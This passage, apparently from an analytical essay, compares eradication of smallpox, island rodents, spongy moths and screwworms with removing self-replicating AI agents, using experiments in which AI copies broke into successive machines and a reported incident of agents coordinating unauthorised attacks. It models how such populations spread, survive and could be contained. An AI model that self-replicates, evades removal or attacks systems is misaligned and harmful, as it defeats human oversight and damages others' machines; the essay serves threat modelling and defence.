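| 8 hours | 8.9 | 3.0 | 0.8 |
| 24 hours | 26.8 | 8.9 | 2.4 |

The calculation assumes that copies never run out of suitable targets, that a failed attempt takes as long as a successful one, and that each copy keeps making new copies until someone removes it. The experiment did not test the last assumption, because each agent made only one copy, which then continued the chain. If each copy made at most one new copy, R could not rise above 1, however slowly defenders removed copies.

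Because R depends on the average removal time, a few copies that survive a long time can outweigh many quick removals. Suppose defenders remove 90% of copies after 10 minutes but need a full day for the rest. The average is then 153 minutes, and R is 2.8 if every attempt succeeds. The Indian programme had a similar problem with patients whose families hid them.

Defenders could also lower *b* by patching the weaknesses that let a replicator in, which would protect a machine much as vaccination protects a person. The vaccination formula suggests they would have to patch about 55% of the vulnerable machines if R is 2.2, and about 96% if R is 26.8. They could start with the machines that an infected computer had contacted, as vaccinators did with a patient's contacts, and network logs might provide a better list than a patient's memory.

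The formula is probably too optimistic for software. It assumes that a replicator wastes attempts on protected machines in proportion to their number, but a capable agent might recognise them quickly and move on. Smallpox vaccine also protected people however the virus reached them, whereas repairing one weakness in a machine leaves it open to attack through another. The agents in the experiment broke into successive machines through three different kinds of weakness.

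## Reaching every animal at once: rats and mice on islands

Health workers could deal with smallpox one outbreak at a time because patients were easy to recognise and the disease spread slowly. Rats on an island hide, can number in the tens of thousands, and breed within months. Conservationists therefore usually spread poison over the whole island, so that every animal comes across some within days, rather than trying to find rats individually.

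### How aerial baiting works

Helicopters drop cereal pellets containing brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. Rodents usually don't fall ill until some days after eating it, and by then they have eaten enough to die. *A lesson for planning rodent eradications* (Samaniego, 2022) says that every rodent's territory must contain palatable bait long enough for the animal to find it and eat a lethal dose.

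Amos, Nichols and colleagues (2016) calculated in *Rat eradication comes within a whisker!* that half a pellet would kill an average rat on Henderson Island in the South Pacific, where helicopters had dropped hundreds of pellets per rat. Crews need a surplus to cover every rat's territory and to allow for bait that other animals eat.

Pilots fly in parallel lines and overlap the strips of bait to leave no gaps. They usually repeat the drop days or weeks later. The second drop can reach animals that missed the first, including young that were still in the nest. Teams normally work in winter, when rodents are fewest, natural food is scarce and breeding has slowed or stopped.

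### How survivors restore a population

Suppose an island has 50,000 rats and the bait kills 99.9% of them. The 50 survivors need to multiply a thousandfold to restore the population, which takes about ten doublings.

| Time to double | Time from 50 rats back to 50,000 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 10 years |
| 6 months | 5 years |
| 10 weeks | about 2 years |

The fastest of these rates is realistic. After the operation on Henderson, fewer than a hundred surviving rats multiplied to roughly two-thirds of the original population in two years, doubling about every ten weeks. Growth slows as food runs short, so the last doubling may take longer than the table shows.

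A campaign therefore needs a kill rate much closer to 100%. If each rat independently has a probability *s* of surviving, the chance that all 50,000 die is

(1 − *s*)^50,000

For this to reach 95%, *s* must be about one in a million. Two drops could achieve that if each killed 99.9% of the rats alive at the time and survival was random. The expected number of survivors would be 50 after the first drop and 0.05 after the second. But if the 50 rats survived because they disliked the pellets, a second drop of the same pellets would kill few of them.

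### The record on islands

The Database of Island Invasive Species Eradications collects reports of such campaigns worldwide. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) analysed 1,550 attempts on 998 islands. Some attempts in the table were planned or unfinished, so the outcomes do not add up to the total.

| Target | Attempts | Succeeded | Succeeded, then reinvaded | Failed | Success rate |
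|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats | 820 | 545 | 135 | 74 | 88.0% |
| Mice | 91 | 51 | 7 | 19 | 72.9% |
| Cats | 117 | 80 | 5 | 12 | 87.0% |
| Rabbits and hares | 89 | 74 | 1 | 7 | 91.4% |
| Stoats and their relatives | 66 | 49 | 7 | 2 | 96.1% |
| All vertebrates | 1,550 | 1,081 | 167 | 146 | 88.1% |

The success rates leave out islands that the animals later reinvaded. This is reasonable for judging whether the removal method works, but it makes the rates less useful for judging whether an island stays clear. With the reinvaded islands included, about 72% of the rat operations with a known outcome had lasting success. Failures are also less likely than successes to be published, although Spatz and colleagues consider their overall rate robust. On inhabited islands, the success rate was 82%.

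Spatz and colleagues do not give separate rates for different climates, but other researchers agree that eradication fails more often in the tropics. *Climate oscillation and the invasion of alien species influence the oceanic distribution of seabirds* attributes the higher risk to constant warmth and rain, land crabs and coconut palms. Where there is food all year, rodents may keep breeding and have less reason to eat pellets, and crabs eat many of the pellets first.

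### South Georgia

South Georgia, a British territory in the South Atlantic, is the largest island ever cleared of rodents. It is 170 km long and covers 3,500 km² (Martin and Richardson 2017, *Rodent eradication scaled up*). Ice covers more than half of it, and the rats and mice lived on about 1,100 km² of the rest. They arrived on sealing and whaling ships and drove many burrowing seabirds, and a songbird found nowhere else, from most of the main island.

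The area was far too large to bait in one season. But glaciers that reached the sea divided it into zones that rodents could not travel between, so the South Georgia Heritage Trust, a small charity, could clear one group of zones and return for the others two years later. The Conversation reported that the 2011 trial covered 128 km², or 12.5% of the land with rodents, and that the rats disappeared within a week. Further phases followed in 2013 and 2015. The glaciers were retreating, so these barriers would not last indefinitely.

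Martin and Richardson describe several departures from the standard method. Deep winter snow could have buried the bait, while summer would have put more birds at risk and left young rats in their nests, so the team began in late summer and worked into autumn. The area was too large for a complete second treatment, so helicopters made three passes in the rat zones: a light one over all the ice-free land, a heavier one with overlapping strips over vegetation, and another along the coast. Rats in the abandoned whaling stations hoarded so many pellets that some buildings looked as though they had never been baited. When workers put out more bait a few days later, nothing took it.

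The Ecologist's *South Georgia declared rodent-free after years of devastation* reports that more than two years after the final drop, searchers returned with chewsticks, tracking tunnels and trained dogs. The survey lasted six months, and three dogs covered 2,420 km with their handlers, according to Discover Wildlife's *Success in South Georgia*. The searchers found no sign of rodents, and the trust declared the island clear in May 2018. According to BPCA, a British pest-control association, the project used more than 300 tonnes of bait and cost £10 million. That is about £90 for each hectare where rodents had lived.

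### Henderson

Henderson is an uninhabited coral island of 43 km², where Pacific rats eat the chicks of ground-nesting petrels. In August 2011 the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB) dropped 75 tonnes of bait there in an operation costing about £1.5 million. Staff stayed for three months without seeing a rat, but a visitor saw one in March 2012.

Amos and colleagues compared the DNA of rats trapped before and after the operation. The later rats closely resembled the earlier ones and differed from rats on other islands, so the population had grown from survivors and not from new arrivals. They also used the DNA to estimate how many rats had survived. When only a few animals breed, chance makes some gene variants more common in their descendants and others rarer, and fewer parents produce a larger change. The change between 50 rats trapped in 2009 and 83 trapped after the operation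 implied about 50 breeding animals, or 60 to 80 rats in total. That range looks too precise, because the estimate of 50 had a margin of about 30 either way. The estimate still suggests that the bait killed about 99.9% of a population of 50,000 to 100,000.

Reviewers found no mistake in the operation. The rats had not become resistant to the poison, since all those that received at least 0.2 mg of brodifacoum per kilogram of body weight died. Amos and colleagues concluded that a few rats had either never encountered the pellets or preferred natural food.

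There is some evidence that the rats preferred natural food to bait. The island had more fruit than expected in 2011, probably because trees had recovered from a drought. In 2013 researchers offered 30 captured rats a choice of pellets and natural foods, and 11 ate no pellets in three days. Those rats were descended from the survivors, so they may have been fussier than the original population. Even so, the result helps explain how rats could survive two bait drops. It also suggests that tastier bait might have solved the problem, but more bait would not have.

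### Gough and Midway

Gough is an island of 65 km² in the South Atlantic. Its mice kill up to 2 million seabirds a year, including chicks of the critically endangered Tristan albatross. The RSPB and its partners spent more than a decade preparing to remove the mice and baited the island in June and July 2021.

The planners worried mostly about rain in the highlands, but bait lasted about six times as long there as in the lowlands, where introduced slugs were eating it. Five days after the second drop, searchers found only about 2 kg of bait per hectare of the almost 12 kg that helicopters had spread. Each slug ate very little, but Samaniego's figures imply about 13 slugs per square metre. In earlier trials, animals other than mice had eaten hardly any bait. The team used its reserve bait for a third drop over much of the lowlands, but a camera later photographed a mouse, as BBC News' *Heartbreak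 over 'failed' bid to remove Gough Island's mice* reported.

The slugs may not fully explain the failure. Cameras had stopped detecting mice before the third drop, so the bait had killed nearly all of them despite the slugs. It became more urgent to learn why a few mice had not eaten the bait when an attempt to remove mice from Midway, a tropical atoll in the Hawaiian archipelago, also failed in 2023. Nearly every attempt against mice had succeeded over the previous 15 years or so.

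Specialists met in New Zealand that November to compare the two islands. Springer, Wolfaardt and colleagues (2024), in *Factors Contributing to Recent House Mouse Eradication Failures on Islands*, report that they considered three explanations:

- the mice could not get enough bait, because invertebrates ate it first;
- the mice would not eat enough, because they preferred other food or were slow to try something new;
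- the bait was not poisonous enough.

They found support for the first two on both islands and thought that weak bait might have contributed on Gough, but could not identify a single cause. Cockroaches and woodlouse-like crustaceans ate bait on Midway, and slugs ate it on Gough. Mice on both islands had also learned to eat live seabirds, so some may have found grain pellets unappealing. Mice are also harder to poison than rats, because they nibble at many foods instead of finishing one and need more brodifacoum relative to their weight.

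These explanations are plausible, but the evidence is poor because few projects collect detailed data during baiting. Springer and colleagues say many projects planned for success and so had little information to help them investigate a failure. As of September 2024, conservationists intended to try again on Gough. They were also still planning an operation on Marion, a larger island in the southern Indian Ocean where mice have attacked seabirds since at least 2003. The University of Cape Town said the failure on Gough had implications for Marion's fundraising but did not materially change the chance of success there.

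The attempt on Gough still helped the birds for a while, and most petrel chicks survived the following season. Popular Science's *These critically endangered albatrosses are being plagued by mice* reported that attacks on seabirds would probably not resume until the mice had again exhausted their preferred food. But a temporary reduction is control rather than eradication, and an expensive form of it if the population recovers within a few years.

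### Harm to other animals

Brodifacoum also kills birds that eat the pellets or feed on poisoned rodents. On South Georgia, 7 of the 30 breeding bird species suffered losses, though all their populations appeared to recover within five years, according to ACAP's *Ridding an island of rats and mice in the South Atlantic*. Before one phase, the team coated brown skua eggs on a nearby island with oil to stop them from hatching, so that the parents could migrate early and avoid the bait. The skuas lost that year's chicks, but they live long enough to breed again in later years.

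The risk is greater when a species lives nowhere else. The Henderson rail is a flightless bird found only on Henderson, and the bait killed about 93% of those left in the wild. The team had kept 75 in captivity in case no wild birds survived, and the population recovered within about three years. *Lessons Learned for Pre-Emptive Capture Management as a Tool for Wildlife Conservation during Oil Spills and Eradication Events* reports that before crews baited New Zealand's Codfish Island in 1998, staff moved every kākāpō, an endangered flightless parrot, except one they could not find.

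Such harm limits how strong the bait can be. Manufacturers can make pellets with 50 parts per million of brodifacoum, about twice the usual concentration, but some countries do not permit them. Regulators may also require new trials, including tests of the effects on other species, before approving a changed recipe. Stronger bait might also taste worse, which would defeat its purpose if some mice already dislike the usual bait.

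The poison is also dangerous to people, livestock and pets, so helicopters cannot drop it over a town. On Ilha do Meio in Brazil, strict rules prevented conservationists from using some proven methods. They monitored the rats, adjusted the baiting as they went, and eradicated the population within five months at a cost of $3,300 per hectare, according to *Lessons from an eradication under multiple constraints of an island rat population of record density*. The South Georgia eradication cost roughly $130 per hectare, probably in part because the island is much larger and benefited from economies of scale.

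### What boundary would an AI population have?

Aerial baiting works when rodents cannot arrive from outside and every animal inside eats the bait. The sea isolates most islands, and glaciers divided South Georgia into smaller areas. On the internet, a copy of a self-replicating AI on one machine can reach vulnerable machines in other countries within seconds. The AI could therefore return to a cleared network as soon as the owner reconnected it, unless the owner had fixed the weakness that let the AI in.

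Some useful boundaries still exist. A company can isolate its own network and wipe every machine on it, and a cloud provider can shut down the computers it rents out. These are somewhat like South Georgia's zones, but nobody can take years to clear them one after another while infected machines elsewhere remain connected.

Defenders could also have much less time. In Palisade's experiment, each new copy took about 54 minutes. If every active copy could keep reproducing at that rate, and suitable machines did not run out, a population that defenders had reduced by 99.9% would recover in about nine hours. If each copy took 28 hours, the figure used earlier for household devices, recovery would take about 12 days. Owners in many countries would have to act at almost the same time, and disconnecting their machines would also interrupt legitimate services.

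Stored copies of an AI are even harder to reach. A rat that avoids poisoned bait still has to eat, so a better bait might kill it, but a copy on a disconnected disk needs nothing that defenders could cut off.

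## Population sizes below which a species dies out

Fewer than a hundred rats survived the baiting of Henderson Island, and they restored most of the population within two years. Some species could not recover from such low numbers, because a few scattered survivors cannot find mates, withstand predators or feed well enough to replace themselves. A campaign can eradicate these species without killing every individual.

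### The Allee effect

A population shows an Allee effect when its growth per individual falls at low numbers. The effect is named after the American ecologist Warder Allee, who reported with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

The most obvious reason a small population may die out is that its members have trouble finding mates. *Population Ecology of Insect Invasions and Their Management* (Liebhold and Tobin, 2008) notes that this can affect even insects that attract mates by scent, and that it tends to be worse where males mature before females. Inbreeding can weaken a small population further.

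Small groups can also lose their protection against predators. Birds that eat 50 caterpillars a day take half of a group of 100, but only 0.5% of a group of 10,000.

Other species need to feed in groups. European spruce bark beetles can colonise a living tree only if large numbers attack it together and overwhelm its defences. Port inspectors in the United States intercepted the species 286 times between 1985 and 2001, and North America has plenty of suitable trees. Liebhold and Tobin report that the species had nevertheless never become established there, and they think the need for a mass attack probably explains why.

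Movement makes these problems worse for a new colony, because no newcomers replace the insects that fly away. A species that travels well may therefore have more trouble establishing itself, but then spread quickly if it succeeds.

### Weak and strong effects

An Allee effect is weak if growth slows at low numbers but stays positive. *Chance establishment for sexual, semelparous species* puts the apple snail, a notorious invader, in this group. The effect is strong if growth turns negative below some critical population size, usually written *A*. A common equation for a strong effect is

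dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K)(N/A − 1)

where *N* is the number of individuals, *K* is the largest number that the environment can support, and *r* sets the speed of change. The last bracket is negative when *N* is below *A*, so the population shrinks. Between *A* and *K* both brackets are positive and it grows.

The table uses an *r* of 0.5 per year, with an *A* of 100 and a *K* of 1,000 taken from an illustration in *Extinction thresholds* (Bascompte, 2003).

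| Population | Rate of change per year | Per individual |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4.5 | −45% |
| 90 | −4.1 | −4.6% |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |
| 110 | +4.9 | +4.5% |
| 500 | +500 | +100% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

A population of 110 would reach 900 in about six years, while one of 90 would fall to a single animal in about 14. Both change slowly at first, so managers who push a population just below *A* might wait years to find out whether the campaign has worked.

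Under a strong Allee effect, *b* falls so far when individuals are rare that R drops below 1. This works against the problem Caughley described, in which *T* rises because rare individuals are hard to find. If *T* rises faster than *b* falls, the population can still recover.

### Extinction by chance

Conservationists define the minimum viable population as the smallest that has a stated chance of surviving for a stated period, such as a 95% chance of lasting 100 years. The definition allows for bad luck, which can destroy a small population even if its members reproduce well on average.

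Suppose R is 1.1 at every population size, and individuals reproduce and die independently at constant rates. The chance that a population starting with *n* individuals eventually dies out is then (1/R)^*n*, which is 91% for one individual, 39% for ten and less than 1% for fifty. A population of 32 would have a 95% chance of lasting indefinitely, so the idea of a minimum viable population still applies even though there is no *A*. Real populations usually need to be larger, since one hard winter can kill many animals together.

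Where a threshold exists, chance also affects whether a population dies out. *Pushed beyond the brink* (2014) describes the widespread view that random fluctuations can carry a population from above the threshold, *A*, to below it. Fluctuations can also carry a population back above *A*, so a campaign would be safer reducing it to well below *A*.

### Isolated colonies of spongy moth

The best-studied case is the spongy moth, formerly called the gypsy moth, whose caterpillars strip the leaves from trees. People accidentally introduced it to the eastern United States in 1869, and it has been spreading through North American forests since. It often spreads when people carry eggs or insects to a new place and start an isolated colony.

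Liebhold and Bascompte (2003), in *The Allee effect, stochastic dynamics and the eradication of alien species*, used historical records of such colonies to estimate how much of a colony a treatment must kill. According to Bascompte, the data were yearly counts of male moths in traps baited with female scent. For sparse colonies, the model reduces to a straight line:

ln(N_(t+1)/N_t) = s(N_t − A)

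The left side is the logarithm of the growth from one year to the next, and *s* is the slope of the line. Growth is zero where *N* equals *A*, and in the fitted line this happens at about 107 trapped males per colony. This number includes only the moths caught, so the whole colony would be larger.

The researchers then added random variation, based on how far the real colonies had deviated from the line, and simulated treatments of different strengths. A treatment that killed more than 80% of the moths was likely to eradicate a colony if the traps had been catching fewer than about 100 males.

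Such colonies were already below the estimated threshold, so the equation without random variation predicts that they would die out untreated. Treatment helps because one or two good years could otherwise lift a colony above the threshold. Killing 80% of a colony would reduce a catch of 100 males to 20, well below the threshold.

To bring a larger colony below the threshold, a treatment must kill a share of 1 − *A*/*N*. With an *A* of 107, this is 47% for a colony of 200 trapped males, 89% for 1,000 and 99% for 10,000. These are minimums, since they leave no margin for chance. The increase with colony size helps explain why early treatment is so much easier.

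The figure of 107 is less certain than the existence of the effect. The model assumed that the traps counted the moths without error. Errors would tend to hide an Allee effect, because an accidentally high count usually precedes an apparent fall, but they could easily shift the estimate of *A*. *Dispersion in time and space affect mating success and Allee effects* (Robinet, Lance and colleagues, 2008) provides more direct evidence for the mechanism. The researchers released and recaptured moths to measure how often males found females at different distances and times, and a model based on those experiments also produced a threshold. The number of moths alone may not predict a colony's fate, however, since *Critical patch size generated by Allee effect in gypsy moth* links survival to a colony's area as well as its density.

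The results of spraying fit the theory. Managers have consistently eradicated sparse colonies with one or two aerial sprays of *Bacillus thuringiensis*, a bacterium that kills caterpillars, even though the treatment kills at most 95% of them under ideal conditions. Liebhold and Tobin (2010), in *Exploiting the Achilles Heels of Pest Invasions*, reject the old belief that eradication requires killing every individual. They are right about these moths, but killing about 99.9% of the population on Henderson was not enough.

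### Raising the threshold

A campaign can also raise *A* above the population size, instead of reducing the population below *A*. Tobin, Berec and Liebhold (2011), in *Exploiting Allee effects for managing biological invasions*, review methods of both kinds and suggest ways to strengthen an existing Allee effect or create a new one. They also suggest using Allee effects to set priorities, because species with strong ones may be less successful invaders.

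Most established methods interfere with mating. Managers can fill the air with artificial female scent so that males cannot find females, trap large numbers of males, or release sterile insects.

A simple model shows how such methods combine. Let λ be the number of surviving offspring per individual when mates are plentiful, and let θ be the population at which half of the females find a mate. The threshold is then

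A = θ/(λ − 1)

If λ is 5 and θ is 400, the threshold *A* is 100. Artificial scent that triples θ raises *A* to 300. An insecticide that kills 40% of each generation cuts λ to 3 and raises *A* to 200. Using both raises *A* to 600, so a colony of 500 would survive either treatment alone but die out under the combination. *Bioeconomic synergy between tactics for insect eradication* (Blackwood, Berec and colleagues, 2012) studies combinations of this kind for the spongy moth.

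The higher threshold lasts only as long as treatment continues. If managers stopped treatment with 150 insects left, *A* would return to 100 and the colony would recover.

### Targets without a threshold

Species that reproduce without mating avoid the most common cause of a threshold, which is difficulty finding mates. A single female hemlock woolly adelgid, an insect that attacks North American hemlocks, can found a colony. Liebhold and Tobin caution that such species may still be subject to another kind of Allee effect. Rats must mate to reproduce, but the survivors on Henderson evidently found mates.

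Most pathogens have no population size below which they die out, because one infected person can start an epidemic. Some parasitic worms are an exception, since a male and a female must meet inside the same host. The share of people who must be vaccinated to eradicate smallpox is a different kind of threshold, because it does not depend on how many people are infected. Bascompte shows that the formula for this share also gives the share of a species' habitat whose destruction would wipe the species out.

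### AI agents that work alone

Erin Crawley and Hidenori Tanaka argued in October 2026 that a population of AI agents could have a critical size if the agents collaborated. In their model, from *Ecology of AI Agents*, the population consists of active systems that can help add more systems. The added systems may be new copies or existing AI systems that the population recruits, so the definition is somewhat broader than that of an AI replicator.

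In the simplest version, each agent works alone. During an interval of length τ, it makes one attempt to add agents, which succeeds with probability *q*. A success adds κ agents on average, and over the same interval the population loses a fraction μ of its members. The expected change is

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

The population grows only if *q* is greater than μ/κ, the ratio of losses to gains. In the notation of the earlier sections, *b* is κq/τ and *T* is τ/μ, so R is κq/μ and the condition is that R must exceed 1. The percentage growth rate is the same for ten agents as for ten thousand, so there is no critical population size.

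### AI agents that collaborate

In the second version, all *N* agents share one attempt per interval. The attempt succeeds with probability *p*(*N*), and a success adds κ agents for every existing agent. The population grows when *p*(*N*) exceeds μ/κ, a threshold Crawley and Tanaka call *p*_crit.

To work out how *p* depends on *N*, they treat an attack as a search through branching sequences of steps. The work grows exponentially with the depth of the search, while each extra level succeeds in a fixed share of the cases that would otherwise have failed. If the agents divide the search without repeating one another's work, then

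p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β)

Here *p*_ref is the success rate in a test with *N*_ref agents, and β measures how much additional agents help. Doubling the population multiplies the failure rate by 2^(−β). Setting *p*(*N*) equal to *p*_crit gives the critical size:

N_crit = N_ref[(1 − p_ref)/(1 − p_crit)]^(1/β)

In Crawley and Tanaka's example, a developer tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10% of the time, but the population needs a 20% success rate to grow. With a β of 0.035, each doubling of the population cuts the failure rate by only 2.4%. For the failure rate to fall from 90% to 80%, the population must be (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 28.9, times larger, which gives a critical size of about 463. The 16 agents in the test would have an R of 0.5, so the developer might conclude that the model was safe. However, a population of 500 of the same agents would be expected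 to grow.

The result is extremely sensitive to its inputs. Each row below changes one number in the example.

| Change | Critical size |
|---|---|
| None | 463 |
| β is 0.025 | about 1,780 |
| β is 0.069 | 88 |
| Sixteen agents succeed 15% of the time | 90 |
| Losses are a quarter lower (*p*_crit = 0.15) | 82 |
| Losses are half as high again (*p*_crit = 0.30) | about 21,000 |

The two alternative values of β are the lowest and highest that Crawley and Tanaka obtained from OpenAI's results on SEC-Bench Pro, a test of writing working exploits for known software flaws. Each estimate rests on three data points, for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents, and the test did not involve setting up new agents. The values from a web-search test were much higher, from 0.113 to 0.328. Crawley and Tanaka use these figures only to check that the model does not contradict existing data, and say they do not know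 whether any real population is near a threshold.

### Testing the model's assumptions

The model assumes that the fraction of agents lost in each interval stays the same at every population size. A large population may attract more attention, which would raise μ and slow its growth. Defenders may take longer to find each agent in a small population. If they took twice as long, μ would halve and the critical size in the example would fall from 463 to 16.

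It also assumes that computers, stolen passwords and other resources never run short. This may be reasonable near the threshold but cannot hold indefinitely.

Collaboration might work less well than the basic model assumes. Crawley and Tanaka try three alternatives with the same inputs:

- If agents duplicate some of one another's work, the critical size rises to about 1,714.
- If a shared bottleneck limits the useful work, it is about 550, but no population can grow if β is below about 0.026.
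- If additional agents eventually get in one another's way, only populations between about 761 and 2,610 grow.

The third case would be best for defenders because the population would stop growing at about 2,610. But Crawley and Tanaka point out that agents could avoid the congestion by splitting into independent groups.

The equation also describes only an average, and individual populations can differ widely from it because all the agents in a joint attempt succeed or fail together. Suppose a success doubles the population and a fifth of the existing agents disappear in every interval. At a 20% success rate, the average population stays level because a few lucky populations grow very large, but one that succeeds exactly once in five intervals shrinks to 1.8 × 0.8⁴, or 74%, of its original size. With these numbers, most populations slightly above 463 would shrink at first, while a lucky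 one well below it could escape extinction.

The basic idea that larger populations do better is still plausible. Crawley and Tanaka cite two supporting cases, though neither involved a population sustaining itself. In a study by Zhan and colleagues, success on software tasks rose with the number of agents up to 1,024. In a 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a message board to share vulnerabilities and coordinate unauthorised attacks on other organisations.

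Crawley and Tanaka propose "ecological red teaming", which would test in a controlled environment how the agents' ability to add members changes with their number. They also propose "population pacing", which would increase the number of deployed agents gradually and keep it below the estimated threshold. The threshold would be estimated again for each generation of models. The gap in testing is large, since OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem. But the table suggests that results from 16 agents would be of little use for predicting how thousands behave, so tests would have to approach the size of the real deployment.

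### What a threshold would mean for removal

If agents' survival did depend on their numbers, defenders would have a much easier task. With a threshold of 463, removing a little over 95% of a population of 10,000 would send the rest into decline, and one spray removes roughly that share of spongy moths.

Defenders might not be able to stop once the population is below the critical size, however. Moths die every year even without spraying, but a running program does not age. Agents in the model disappear because their computing budgets run out, they lose access to machines, or defenders shut them down. If defenders cause most of the losses, the population will keep declining only while they find and remove agents at the same rate, because the critical size falls as soon as they slow down.

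Defenders might also raise the threshold by cutting the channels through which agents share discoveries, much as artificial scent keeps moths from finding mates. That would lower β, although agents could look for other ways to communicate.

None of this would help against copies that can each replicate alone, as Qwen3.6-27B did in Palisade's experiment. If each copy can replicate faster than defenders remove it, any survivor can restart the population, so defenders have to find every copy. But agents might have to collaborate to get past stronger defences than those in the experiment. A population could then have a threshold on well-protected networks, while even a few copies could persist on badly protected ones, which would act as a reservoir.

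Stored copies could also be used to replace a population that had fallen below a threshold. Someone with the weights and enough computers could start 500 agents at once, and the new population would begin above 463.

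## Releasing sterile insects

Managers can make fertile mates scarce by flooding an area with sterile males of the same species. They rear the insects in a factory, sterilise them with radiation and release them, often from aircraft. A wild female that mates with a sterile male lays eggs that do not hatch. If enough females mate with sterile males in every generation, the population dies out without anyone having to find the wild insects.

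Releasing sterile insects to control a pest is called the sterile insect technique. Klassen and Curtis (2005) write in *History of the Sterile Insect Technique* that researchers in Moscow, Tanganyika and the United States thought of it independently in the 1930s and 1940s. The American version led to the first large campaign, against the New World screwworm, a fly whose larvae eat the living flesh of cattle, other mammals and sometimes people.

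### Sterilising a fly

A screwworm female lays up to 450 eggs at a time on the edge of a wound, and the larvae from one batch can kill a small animal. Males mate repeatedly, but a female mates only once, so if her mate is sterile, none of her eggs hatch.

*Eradication of screw-worms through release of sterilized males* (Bushland, Lindquist and Knipling, 1955) recounts that Edward Knipling of the US Department of Agriculture proposed experiments with sterilised males in 1947. In 1950 his colleagues tried sterilising screw-worms with an X-ray machine at an army hospital in San Antonio. An absorbed radiation dose of about 50 grays sterilised pupae shortly before the adults emerged, and the males still competed equally for mates. According to the UN food agency FAO, the campaigns later used gamma rays, which damage the chromosomes in the sperm so that the embryo dies.

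The method suits only some insects. Mastrangelo and Welch (2012), in *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns*, list five requirements. People must be able to rear the species in huge numbers, sterilisation must not spoil its mating behaviour, and the released insects must spread out well. Females should normally mate only once, and the wild population must be sparse. Screwworms are very sparse, probably numbering no more than 200 adult females per square kilometre.

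### Knipling's model

Knipling (1955) set out the principles of the method in *Possibilities of Insect Control or Eradication*. His model assumes that wild males and wild females are equal in number, and that each wild female mates with a male chosen at random. With *N* wild females and *S* sterile males, the share of females that mate with a fertile male is *N*/(*N* + *S*).

Suppose that without any releases each female would leave one daughter, so the population would stay level. The next generation is then

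N' = N × N/(N + S)

The table starts with a million wild females, and managers release two million sterile males in every generation.

| Generation | Wild females | Sterile males per wild male | Females that mate with a sterile male |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 2 | 66.7% |
| 2 | 333,333 | 6 | 85.7% |
| 3 | 47,619 | 42 | 97.7% |
| 4 | 1,107 | 1,806 | 99.94% |
| 5 | under 1 | | |

Each release of the same size stops a larger share of the population from breeding than the last, whereas hunters remove a smaller share as animals become rare and wary. The two million sterile males look for mates themselves, so together they reach nearly all the remaining females, even though any one male is less likely to meet a wild female in the fourth generation than in the first.

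Real insects can multiply quickly. If each fertile mating leaves *r* daughters that survive to breed, the equation becomes

N' = rN × N/(N + S)

The population falls only while *N* is below *S*/(*r* − 1). Long (2019) also derives this limit in *Sterile Insect Technique for the Elimination of Screwworm Flies*. With an *r* of 5 and two million sterile males, the limit is 500,000. A population of a million would grow to about 1.7 million despite the releases, but one of 400,000 would disappear in seven generations. Managers facing a million females could release more than four million sterile males per generation. They could also manage with two million if insecticide or a cold winter first killed 60% of the wild insects.

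This limit is an Allee threshold that the managers have created. It also depends on the quality of the factory insects. If a sterile male has half a wild male's chance of mating, two million of them count as one million, and the limit in the example falls to 250,000.

Releasing fewer sterile males as the wild population shrinks, to keep the ratio between them constant, might save money but would lose the method's main advantage. Starting from 400,000 wild females and an *r* of 5, a constant ratio of five sterile males to one wild male would shrink the population by only a sixth per generation. Getting below one female would take 71 generations, instead of seven if the number released stayed constant.

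### From Curaçao to Panama

In the first field trial, on Sanibel Island off Florida, every egg mass that researchers collected was sterile within eight weeks. But the island is only 4 km from the mainland, and fertile flies kept arriving. The researchers moved to Curaçao, a more isolated Caribbean island of about 460 km², and flew in irradiated pupae from Florida in paper bags. The table summarizes the campaign as Mastrangelo and Welch describe it. Some early figures count only males, while later ones count both sexes.

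| Area | Period | Scale of releases or production | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanibel Island | 1951–1953 | 39 sterile males per km² a week | Wild flies kept arriving |
| Curaçao | 1954 | 155 sterile males per km² a week | Eradication in 14 weeks |
| South-eastern United States | 1957–1959 | Factory output above 50 million flies a week | Free of screwworms in 1959 |
| South-western United States | From 1962 | Factory capacity of 200 million a week | Official freedom in 1966, then more outbreaks |
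| Mexico | 1972–1991 | New factory with a capacity of 500 million a week | Official freedom in 1991 |
| Guatemala to Costa Rica | 1986–1999 | Up to 120 million a week in one country | Last case in Costa Rica in 1999 |
| Panama | 1998–2006 | About 80 million a week | Official freedom in 2006 |

The organisers used cold weather where they could. The winter of 1957–58 was one of the coldest in Florida's history, and they raised production from 2 million to 14 million flies a week to take advantage of it. They started early in Texas, in February 1962, for the same reason.

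The south-eastern campaign cost $10 million, about half of what livestock owners there had been losing every year. Protecting the south-west was harder because screwworms could cross from Mexico anywhere along a 2,400 km border. The United States and Mexico agreed in 1972 to push the fly south to the Isthmus of Tehuantepec, which is only 190 km wide. Further study showed that a barrier in Panama would need 40 million sterile flies a week, compared with 150 million at Tehuantepec. A permanent defence was therefore likely to be cheaper in Panama, although moving it there meant eradicating the fly from seven more countries.

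The whole eradication cost more than $750 million, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019). Mastrangelo and Welch put the benefit to producers at over $1 billion a year. Rearing and releasing a thousand flies cost about $1.40.

But the spending had to continue because South America still had screwworms. In 2012 the programme was releasing 25 to 50 million sterile males a week over 30,000 km² near the Colombian border. *An early female lethal system of the New World screwworm*, from 2020, gives a lower figure of 15 million flies. A zone of that size would cost about $5.5 million a year at Mastrangelo and Welch's average of $182 per square kilometre. The barrier eventually failed. *Of cattle and humans* reports that Panama declared an emergency in July 2023.

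Screwworms also returned to Curaçao in 1975, probably with imported livestock. This time researchers first dropped small cardboard tubes containing an insecticide, food and a chemical that smells like a wound. Judging by trap catches, the baits removed 65% to 85% of the flies. The researchers then released 1,575 sterile flies per square kilometre a week, and the remaining population was gone within four weeks, compared with 14 weeks in 1954. The baits probably helped, but the researchers also released about five times as many sterile males as in 1954, assuming half of the released flies were male.

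### Outbreaks despite the releases

In 1971 the American programme released an average of 135 million sterile flies a week. The following year the south-western United States had about 95,600 cases, the worst outbreak of the campaign.

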